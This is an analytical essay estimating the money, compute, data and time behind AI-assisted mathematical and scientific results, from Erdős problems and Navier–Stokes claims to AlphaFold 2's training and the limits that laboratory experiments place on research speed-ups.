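Even $10,000 is probably a little low. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its cost at an older model's rates. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent between $545 and $572. The researchers corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405, but the $10,000 estimate still assumes that each attempt stopped at $300. At the actual prices, the run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, or about $12,000 each.

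Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. The combined results include the original run.

| Conjecture (number in Bloom's catalogue) | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums (1) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable (74) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
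| Prime factors of sums (126) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside dense graphs (548) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates for two-part graphs (571) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. That is more than 30 times the cost of the most expensive successful attempt. The first $37,000 or so produced three of the five solutions, and the remaining $180,000 produced only two more, partly because some of it was spent on problems that Astra had already solved.

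The successes were also unevenly spread. If every problem had the same 3% chance of being solved in each attempt, the odds against solving a particular problem in all six attempts would be more than a billion to one. Some problems were well within Astra's reach and most apparently were not, so repeating the attempts fifty times would not solve them all.

A stronger model can change this quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, counting those from any source. Many came from a single release by OpenAI.

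Writing the proof in Lean probably raises these prices, because the money may run out before a model finishes translating a correct argument. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about points exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

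### The October release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it had not made public. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

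The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, is a poor estimate of the success rate. Some of the results are partial, a family may cover more than one problem, and OpenAI released only the manuscripts it judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether the 4,000 were as hard as Bloom's 68 or mostly much easier.

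The three-hour figure is for an average result and doesn't include the time the model spent on failures. If each failure also took three hours, the model spent 12,000 hours on the 4,000 problems, or about 32 hours per family of results. The true figure could be much higher. In Epoch's test, failed attempts generally cost more than successful ones, because a model that finds nothing continues until its budget runs out. Willison (2026) noticed a similar omission in August, when OpenAI announced ten earlier results and their cost, but not how many problems it had spent money on without success.

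Mathematicians are still checking the October results. By late November, about 42% of the main ones had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a low rate, but the true error rate may be higher because more than half of the main results lack a formal check. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

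Checking the unformalised proofs could easily take more time than finding them did. Suppose 58% of the 372 families need a human check, and each check takes an expert two weeks, or 80 working hours. That comes to more than 17,000 hours of expert time. If finding the proofs took three hours of machine thinking per family, the total was about 1,100 hours. Two weeks may be too low an estimate, because some of the papers are very badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

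### Navier–Stokes and the other prize problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) claims to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions the official problem allows.

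About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write. OpenAI puts the cost in the millions of dollars, according to The Next Web. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations.

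If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used about a century of machine time. A single agent might have needed less, because many of the 10,000 presumably repeated one another's work. It might also have needed more, because it would have had no other agents to exchange ideas with. We therefore can't tell from the 88 hours how much of the search was serial.

The token count also leaves out some of the work behind the result. OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and several others, using about 300 billion output tokens altogether. Its researchers also steered the search. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each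 group and pass them to the others.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising the 166-page proof by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, compared with OpenAI's 17 hours. This comparison exaggerates the saving because it sets person-hours against elapsed time for an unknown number of AI copies. The estimate also assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Still, the saving in elapsed time must have been very large.

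Lean accepts the formal proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that it does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. TVP World notes that the Clay Institute will accept a solution only after publication in an approved outlet and a waiting period.

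More claims followed in the autumn, at different stages of checking:

- **Yang–Mills theory.** On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of this problem, that the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean version addresses the right question. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published by then, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.
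- **The Riemann hypothesis.** On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof of this conjecture about prime numbers, made with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement was the real hypothesis. The two reports may refer to different checks, one of the code and one of the statement.
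- **Navier–Stokes without an outside force.** Alpöge and Buckmaster posted this proof on the same day. It relies on a numerical certificate that they had not released by 25 November.

### Why the easy problems fall first

A search through a large collection of problems will tend to solve the easiest ones first, whether or not anyone knew they were easy. In an extreme case in October 2025, GPT-5 found existing papers with solutions that Bloom had missed, and an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that it had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the mistake. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the genuine solutions since then concerned obscure problems that needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. They make exceptions for a few famous problems, including the unit distance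 conjecture.

The two halves of the Yang–Mills problem differ in how much earlier work there is to build on. OpenAI's proof of the first half builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. On his account, the work mainly lacked skilled labour, which AI can now supply in bulk. The second half, which concerns the masses of the particles, has no such groundwork, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The amount of computation used for the first half is therefore almost no help in estimating how much the second will need.

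An average cost can hide this difference. Suppose that, of 100 open problems, ten can be solved with $1,000 of computing each and the other 90 need $1 million each. A laboratory that spends $1,000 on every problem solves ten for $100,000, an average of $10,000 each, but its eleventh solution will cost $1 million. To estimate the cost of the next problem, a forecaster should look at the failed attempts on the problems most like it, and at how much the searchers spent before giving up.

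A problem also becomes cheaper to solve once it is known to be solvable. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who says that two earlier models have since proved one of the August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, models could probably have found the proof some time earlier, and much of the difficulty lay in deciding that the problem was worth trying. The cost of repeating a known success excludes the work of making that decision and the money spent on problems that turned out not to be worth trying.

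How far these prices apply to other sciences depends on how reliably a program can check an answer. A new error-correcting code for a quantum computer resembles an Erdős problem in this respect, because researchers can test candidates in simulation, if they trust its assumptions about noise. But no program can yet certify a predicted protein shape as reliably as Lean certifies a proof, so an AI that generated a million candidate shapes would still need a laboratory structure, or a model trained on many of them, to recognise the right one.

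## What AlphaFold took in years, compute and data

AlphaFold 2 is the best-documented case of an AI system solving a long-standing scientific problem, if the problem is defined as predicting the static shape of a single protein. Its developers published the method and the hardware, CASP's assessors scored the predictions blind, and public records show how the Protein Data Bank (PDB) grew. A forecaster can therefore put real numbers into T ≈ C/R + D + n × t. The final training run probably cost less than a laboratory typically spends on one protein structure, while the data cost billions of dollars and took decades to collect.

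### The slow years and the fast ones

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. By the early 1990s several groups were claiming rapid progress in predicting new ones, but *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) notes that some of them may have "predicted" structures they already knew. CASP, a blind test of prediction methods, removed that possibility in 1994. Its first results were poor, and essentially random for proteins with no relative of known structure. After the second round, in 1996, one assessor said that failure was no longer certain.

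Better ways of finding a protein's distant relatives brought some gains until the fifth round, in 2002. The PDB grew roughly sixfold between then and the twelfth round, in 2016, but overall progress nearly stopped, so more data alone was evidently not enough.

The standstill ended when researchers got better at inferring contacts from amino acids that change together across related sequences. The idea was old, but for years it had produced too many false contacts because correlations spread. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also seem to change together. From around 2010, new statistical methods considered all the pairs at once and separated direct contacts from indirect ones much better. In 2017 researchers showed that neural networks could do this with fewer related sequences, and could estimate distances as well as contacts.

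Several leading groups used such networks in 2018, and the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 to over 60. One of these groups was DeepMind, a newcomer, whose first AlphaFold turned the predicted distances into a kind of energy score and adjusted the chain until the score was as low as possible. CASP adds up how far each group's predictions stand above the average. AlphaFold had the highest total on the hardest proteins, 52.8 against 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. Still, it produced the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

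The scores below are GDT_TS, out of 100. Each round used different proteins, so small differences between years mean little.

| Year | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | The PDB opens | Seven structures |
| 1994 | First CASP | Close to random on the hardest proteins |
| 2002–2016 | Fifth to twelfth CASP | Little overall change; about 40 on the hardest proteins at the end |
| 2018 | First AlphaFold | Best scores on the hardest proteins pass 60 |
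| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Median of 92.4 on all targets; usually above 80 on the hardest |
| 2022 | Fifteenth CASP | Small gain for single proteins, large gain for complexes |
| 2024 | AlphaFold 3; sixteenth CASP | Almost no further gain for single proteins |
| 2026 | Seventeenth CASP | Press reports give ranks but no scores |

AlphaFold 2 was an entirely new design. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

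AlphaFold 2's results were so good that one assessor, who didn't yet know which group had produced them, wondered whether it had cheated. Lupas and his colleagues offered as a test a membrane protein whose structure they had failed for almost ten years to work out from X-ray data, so nobody could have looked up the answer. With AlphaFold 2's predictions, they solved it readily. Other teams' predictions got the overall shape about right but had too many local errors to solve the structure.

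### The plateau after 2020

Predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. The top group's average accuracy rose from 71.6 in 2022 to 77.4 in 2024 on the stricter GDT_HA scale, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. The proteins had probably become easier, since ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, also rose from 64.7 to 72.2 despite having changed little. The top group's lead over ColabFold shrank over the same period.

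Using more compute on the same kind of network also did little to improve predictions. In the 2024 round, a group called MassiveFold generated about 8,000 predictions for each of many targets and gave them to all the teams. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that this helped some weaker teams but did not generally improve the best results. CASP (2026) describes a performance plateau, and its latest round concentrated on cases where deep learning still falls short. One team, which 毛 and 杨 report won several categories, ran multiple prediction programs in parallel on a Tianhe supercomputer and selected the best candidates.

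Newer systems mostly extend the approach to other tasks. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA and RNA. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released ESMFold2 in May, building on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. By Biohub's own account, ESMFold2 leads standard benchmarks at predicting how proteins bind to one another. Researchers have also added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes to the public AlphaFold database, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. General-purpose models haven't caught up on AlphaFold's original task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports results at or above the level of specialised models on most protein tasks, but a clear weakness in predicting complete structures.

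### Which years to count

AlphaFold 2 took 49 years counting from the start of the Protein Data Bank, or 26 counting from the first CASP, the protein structure prediction contest. DeepMind's own work on proteins began in 2016 and took about four years, with about two between its CASP entries. Training the final network took 11 days. Predicting the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute.

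The right figure for a forecast depends on the starting point. A field with no data archive and no method is where protein science was in 1971. A laboratory that has today's PDB and AlphaFold's published design needs days or weeks. DeepMind's four years are the closest match for an AI facing a new problem with plenty of existing data, because DeepMind had the data but still had to find the method.

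The size of the team is harder to establish. The 2021 paper has 34 authors, but some of them probably joined late or worked on it part-time. If an average of ten people worked on it for four years, the total would be 40 person-years. If all 34 worked throughout, it would be 136. Both figures are small compared with the rest of the field's effort. If 100 groups of three people had worked on the problem since 1994, they would have spent nearly 8,000 person-years.

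DeepMind also used that earlier work, including other groups' evidence from related sequences. After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi proposed that a single network should learn the whole task from sequence to structure, and AlphaFold 2 did this. Lupas and colleagues suspect that people could never have solved the problem without such networks, because the patterns are too complex for a human mind. That is hard to test, and people designed the network that solved it.

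### How AlphaFold 2 works

**Related sequences.** AlphaFold 2 starts from an alignment of related protein sequences found in several databases. One of them, the Big Fantastic Database, holds about 2.2 billion sequences, many from samples of soil and seawater. Accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves only a little beyond 100. The program can also use the known structures of a few related proteins as templates.

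AlphaFold's network stores its working information in two tables. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid in the target protein. The pair table, or pair representation, has a row and a column for each amino acid in the target, so a chain of 300 has 90,000 entries. Each entry in the pair table is a list of numbers that comes to describe how two amino acids relate in space.

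A part of the network called the Evoformer updates both tables in 48 successive blocks. In each block, patterns in the alignment change the pair table, and the pair table affects which parts of the alignment receive most weight. The entries in the pair table also have to fit together geometrically. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart. The network therefore updates the A–C entry using the A–B and B–C entries for every possible B. This makes the rule easy for the network to learn, though the designers didn't impose it as a fixed constraint.

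The number of such triangles grows with the cube of the chain's length, so longer proteins need much more compute. On a single graphics chip, a protein of 256 amino acids takes about 0.6 minutes, while one of 2,500, roughly ten times the length, takes 2.1 hours, or about 200 times as long.

The next part of the network, the structure module, places the amino acids in space. It treats each one as a rigid triangle that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts and rotates them over several rounds. The chain can break during this process, because otherwise every local correction would also move the rest of the protein. A conventional physics program corrects the bonds at the end, which makes the structure more realistic but no more accurate.

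AlphaFold 2 then feeds its result back into the network, a step called recycling. It makes four passes through the 48 blocks, for a total of 192 blocks in sequence. Jumper and colleagues trained an extra structure module for each block to see the intermediate shapes. For one protein, the network reached the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces almost until the end.

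During training, the developers compared each prediction with the laboratory structure. They lined the two up from the position of each amino acid in turn, measured how far off the atoms were, and capped the penalty for large errors. They then changed the network's 97 million adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developers also hid some letters in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, which helped it learn how changes at one position relate to changes at another.

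In a step called self-distillation, the developers used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. They made the predicted examples harder by cropping the proteins and removing some of the related sequences. Self-distillation improved accuracy considerably. It is a modest case of an AI system helping to train its successor, although people designed the procedure.

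### The compute for the final run

The amount of computation follows from the number of chips, their top speed, the time they ran and the share of the top speed they actually reached. Jumper and colleagues used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip made for AI. The main training stage took about a week and fine-tuning took about four more days. Google rates a TPU v3 chip, which has two cores, at 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 128 cores could deliver at most 7.9 × 10¹⁵. Eleven days is about 9.5 × 10⁵ seconds, which gives

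7.9 × 10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁵ ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is a ceiling, because no real training run keeps its chips at full speed. At 40% of full speed, a good rate for a large run, the total would be 3 × 10²¹. It may have been lower, because AlphaFold 2's design makes it hard to keep chips busy. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) analysed the training of OpenFold, the copy of AlphaFold 2, on Nvidia chips. About 65% of the training time went on operations that spend more time moving data than calculating. The attention operations, which weigh the parts of the tables against one another, reached only 26% of their theoretical speed. If AlphaFold 2 averaged 10% of full speed, its total was below 10²¹. These estimates count the original hardware as 128 TPU cores, as the AlphaFold 2 paper specifies. *ScaleFold* describes it as 128 TPUs, which would double the estimates if read as whole chips.

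Even 3 × 10²¹ FLOP is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 170,000 times as much as the AlphaFold 2 run. At the roughly $8 an hour that Google used to charge for eight TPU v3 cores, the 11 days of AlphaFold 2 training would have cost about $34,000.

These figures cover one network. DeepMind first trained a network for self-distillation and then five final networks, and for each protein it used the prediction with the highest confidence. Six full runs would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or less if some networks shared a training stage.

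The FLOP total also leaves out the search for related sequences, which runs on ordinary processors. In *OpenProteinSet*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaFold 2's unpublished collection of alignments. They used over four million hours of computing to produce more than 16 million alignments. If each hour used one processor core at 4 cents, the alignments cost $160,000, nearly five times as much as the final training run.

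### Why more chips helped only so much

Zhu and colleagues cut the main training stage from seven days to 10 hours, making it about 17 times faster. They used up to 2,080 Nvidia H100 chips, whose combined top speed is about 260 times that of the original 128 cores. At full speed, the H100s could have done the arithmetic for this stage in about 15 minutes.

Serial steps limit how quickly AlphaFold 2 can be trained. It learned from about 10 million samples in batches of 128, which took about 78,000 steps, each starting from the network that the previous step had produced. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but training fails when a batch exceeds 256, so it needs at least 39,000 steps however many chips are available. The original run took about eight seconds per step. Finishing in ten hours would require steps of about half a second with batches of 128, or about one second with batches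 of 256.

Beyond 256 chips, several chips have to share each protein, which earlier software handled badly. Using two chips per protein made training only 1.42 times as fast, four made it 1.57 times as fast, and eight brought no gain. Each step launched more than 150,000 small operations, and all the chips had to wait for the slowest. About 10% of the batches also took much longer to prepare. Zhu and colleagues merged many of the small operations and let the chips begin with whichever batch was ready.

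Testing a new design takes far less time than training it fully. Ahdritz and colleagues found that a network of this kind can reach up to 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time, which is about eight hours of an 11-day run. They trained 15 copies of OpenFold for 10,000 steps each, starting from different random numbers. On a measure of how well local distances match the true structure, where 1 is perfect, the copies averaged 0.866 and the fully trained version scored 0.907.

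Researchers can therefore reject a bad idea within a day. They can't judge a small improvement that quickly, because the scores of the 15 identical designs ranged from 0.848 to 0.881 by chance alone. The last few points take a lot of compute, but they are important. Going from 0.866 to 0.907 removes almost a third of the remaining error, and AlphaFold 2 needed that kind of accuracy to compete with experiments. When fully trained, OpenFold came very close to AlphaFold 2, averaging a GDT_TS of 73.8 on targets from the 2022 round, against 74.6.

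### The compute for failed experiments

DeepMind reported the hardware for its final design but not the computation it used on designs that failed. Its paper does show that there were many other runs, because DeepMind retrained the network with one component removed at a time. It found that many components contributed to the accuracy and that no single one explained it.

OpenFold gives a rough idea of how much more computing power a whole project needs than a single training run. Its developers needed millions of dollars' worth, which they sought from drug companies, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. At $34,000 per run, $3 million would pay for almost 90 runs, and the developers were copying a design they knew would work. The comparison is loose because OpenFold's money also paid for later models and chip prices have changed.

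If DeepMind made 1,000 trial runs, each a tenth as long as the final one, they would add 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a hundred times the final run but less than a thousandth of the computation for Grok 4. Even 10,000 full-length failures would use only 6% as much computation as Grok 4. The unreported experiments could therefore raise the estimate for AlphaFold 2 a hundredfold without making it a large project by 2025 standards.

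The experiments matter more for elapsed time. If each round took a week and depended on the one before, DeepMind could have run at most about 100 rounds in the two years between its CASP entries. In the formula, *n* would then be at most about 100 and *t* about a week. These experiments ran on computers; a laboratory that had to make and measure a protein in each round would have needed much longer.

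### What the data cost

The PDB's managers assume that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. The archive holds well over 200,000 structures, so they estimate that replacing it would cost more than $23 billion. AlphaFold 2 learned only from structures released by the end of April 2018, when the PDB held about 140,000. At $100,000 each, replacing those would cost about $14 billion, or about 400,000 times as much as the final training run.

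DeepMind paid none of this, because the structures in the PDB are free to use and biologists had determined them mostly with public money. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), an essay on the Lasker Award for AlphaFold, stresses that the achievement depended on decades of such work. A project in a field without an archive would have to pay for its own data or wait for others to collect it. Laboratories now add about 15,000 structures to the PDB each year. At that rate, collecting 140,000 from scratch would take more than nine years, and *D* would be larger than every other term in the estimate.

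After those decades of work, experimental structures still covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). AlphaFold 2 could learn from this partial record because it also had billions of sequences with no known structure. When its developers repeated their 2020 predictions without the Big Fantastic Database, the average score fell by 0.4 points. It fell by 0.7 without another collection of sequences from environmental samples, and by 6.1 without both, so either collection could largely make up for the loss of the other.

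### How far a better method can replace data

AlphaFold 2 made the biggest improvement in CASP's history, mainly because its method was better. It raised scores on the hardest proteins from the low 60s in the 2018 round to above 80. The protein structures it was trained on all dated from before May 2018, so nearly all of them were available to every team in that round.

A good method may also need far fewer structures than the PDB contains. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Methods*, OpenFold's developers describe retraining the network on random samples of the PDB. Early in training, the network was essentially as accurate with 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the full training set, as with all of them. At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion instead of $14 billion, and the world's laboratories could now produce them in about eight months.

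This is probably too optimistic for a new field. The retrained networks still had the full databases of related sequences, and researchers had used the whole archive to develop and test the design. A random sample of a mature archive is also more varied than the first 10,000 results a field collects, which tend to be the easy ones.

The PDB passed 10,000 entries around 1999, but nobody could have built AlphaFold 2 then because sequence databases were far too small, computers were too slow, and the method did not exist. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of 2000, had a top speed of about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and would have needed nearly eight years to perform the 3 × 10²¹ FLOP that AlphaFold 2 used. By 2018 the data and computing power were available, and a better method could produce results quickly.

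More data still helps where examples are scarce. In a recent project, drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, further on 20,167 unpublished structures of proteins bound to drug-like and other small molecules. Its share of highly accurate predictions on 1,056 test structures rose from about a third to more than half, according to Inc. Russia. One participant estimated that the public archive might hold only about 10,000 such structures, in which case the companies would have roughly tripled the supply. The work has not yet passed peer review, and outside researchers cannot freely test the model.

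### What one success can show about other problems

AlphaFold 2 shows that a small team can solve a famous problem in about four years with modest computing power, if it has a large archive of data, a blind test and useful ideas from earlier researchers. Nothing suggests that four years was the minimum. But people cite the case because it succeeded, and DeepMind could choose a problem that suited its methods. To estimate how often such projects succeed, a forecaster also has to count the failures.

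CASP's other categories are a fairer sample, because the same teams have worked on them with similar tools. Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022, within two years of AlphaFold 2, but progress has since been slower. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the top score for ordinary complexes rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 out of 1 between 2022 and 2024. For its 2026 round, CASP listed areas that still needed work, including antibodies attached to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins with several shapes, and very large or unusual proteins.

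RNA is the closest comparison. Like a protein, it is a chain that folds into a shape, and CASP tests predictions of that shape in the same way. In the 2024 round, which had 42 RNA targets, almost all predictions were poor when there was no related structure to use as a template, and the best deep-learning methods did no better than older ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, though RNA may also be a harder problem in itself. A forecaster in 2020 who assumed RNA would take the four years DeepMind spent on proteins would have expected a solution by 2024.

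## Estimating the time that experiments add

Researchers developing a network like AlphaFold 2 can reject a bad design within a day, because all their tests run on computers. A biologist testing whether a drug slows ageing in mice may wait two years for one result. When experiments are that slow, the time spent on them, *n* × *t*, is the largest term in *T* ≈ *C*/*R* + *D* + *n* × *t*, and the estimate depends mainly on how much of that time AI could eliminate.

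### A three-year project done faster

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, give a simple formula for a research project that uses AI:

total time = compressible time / speed-up factor + non-compressible time

Compressible time is the part that better tools could shorten. Biology sets the non-compressible part, for example through the rate at which cells grow or tumours develop. Their example is an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of those 12 months cannot shrink. If a far more capable AI made the thinking 100 times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take

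24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

That is a tenfold speed-up. The table also shows the total in months for smaller speed-ups. Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a twofold speed-up realistic with the AI of 2025.

| | Laboratory work at normal speed | Twice as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking at normal speed** | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **Twice as fast** | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
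| **100 times as fast** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Even if thinking and laboratory work took no time, the three months would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 36/3, or twelve. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save less than a week. The part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. In Blekhman's example, from *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, so doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

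The three fixed months are an assumption, and they affect the result more than either speed-up factor does. If six of the 12 laboratory months were fixed, the project would take about 6.5 months and the speed-up would be less than sixfold. If only one month were fixed, the speed-up would be about 21-fold.

The 24 months of thinking also include some waiting, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except the experiments themselves as cognitive work, including ethics approval and peer review. They cite average approval times of 50 to 138 days and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks. If approval still took 50 days and peer review 17 weeks, the project would last about nine months, and the speed-up would fall from tenfold to fourfold.

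### Where the speed-up factors came from

The factors of 100 and 25 come from a review of publications up to March 2025. It found 20 speed-up figures in 16 publications. Most of the figures fell into either a lower group, below 3, or a higher group, above 10 for laboratory work and above 50 for thinking. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the lower group for current AI and the higher group for a future system, choosing values they considered conservative.

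Many of the high figures compare one task done by AI with a rough estimate of how long people take, which is thin evidence for a whole project. For example, the program PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours, which gives a speed-up of 75 to 300. The researchers acknowledge that gains this large have appeared only on specific tasks, and that published results probably lean optimistic. As a longer example, they cite a drug for lung scarring that a company took from discovery to preclinical candidate in 18 months. This usually takes at least five or six years, so the company was three or four times faster.

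They also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led studies published in prominent journals. Each judged the factors against one of their own projects. These projects had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought a factor of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought 100 was too high for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered said the same about designing experiments.

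Opinions were more divided on paperwork. Four of seven experts thought a hundredfold speed-up was plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing papers, and three of eight for publication. According to the paper's abstract, the experts found strong acceleration of writing, review and publication plausible, which somewhat overstates their agreement. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit.

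Eight people are too few to settle what the factors should be. The researchers chose whom to invite and showed them the published speed-ups before asking for their views, which may have influenced the answers. Leading a successful biology project also doesn't make someone good at predicting what future AI can do. But the doubts about experiments deserve some weight, because the experts knew what had taken time in their own projects.

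### What could shorten each delay

A forecaster can improve on a single non-compressible figure by listing the delays separately and asking what would shorten each one.

| Delay | What could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cell growth and ageing | A faster-growing organism, or an early sign that predicts the later result | The growth time of whatever the researchers use, and the work of showing that the substitute is reliable |
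| Instrument queues | More instruments, better scheduling, fewer wasted runs | The measurement itself |
| Shipping | Making materials and testing them on one site | Samples available in only one place |
| Approvals | Permission in advance for standard procedures, or faster reviewers | Decisions that the law or an institution reserves for people |
| Replication | Running the repeats at the same time | Repeats that depend on an earlier result |

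The time cells and animals take to grow is the hardest delay to shorten directly. Many human cells in culture divide about once a day, while some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so moving an experiment into bacteria can make it dozens of times faster. That doesn't help when the question is about human cells. Mice need roughly nine weeks per generation, so breeding a strain over three generations takes about six months. Blekhman notes that some disease models give no useful result until the animals have aged.

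Queues and shipping depend mostly on money and organisation. An AI could schedule a microscope better, but it could not run two samples at once through a microscope that takes only one. Some equipment is too expensive to duplicate. DeBardeleben points out that particle accelerators have limited beam time and telescopes have limited observing time, however easy it becomes to think of ways to use them. Quantum engineers have to wait for factories to make their chips and for refrigerators to cool them.

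Approvals involve little work compared with the time they take. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, reviewers spent about six hours on each report. AI could quickly prepare and check the documents, but the decision would still wait for a committee unless the institution changed its rules. According to Blekhman, a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and contracts for sharing data or materials between universities can take many months.

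The supply of volunteers also limits clinical trials. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make this worse by finding treatments for ever narrower groups of patients. If a trial needs 300 patients and 3,000 eligible people volunteer each year, recruitment takes about five weeks. If the treatment suits only a tenth of those volunteers, recruitment takes a year.

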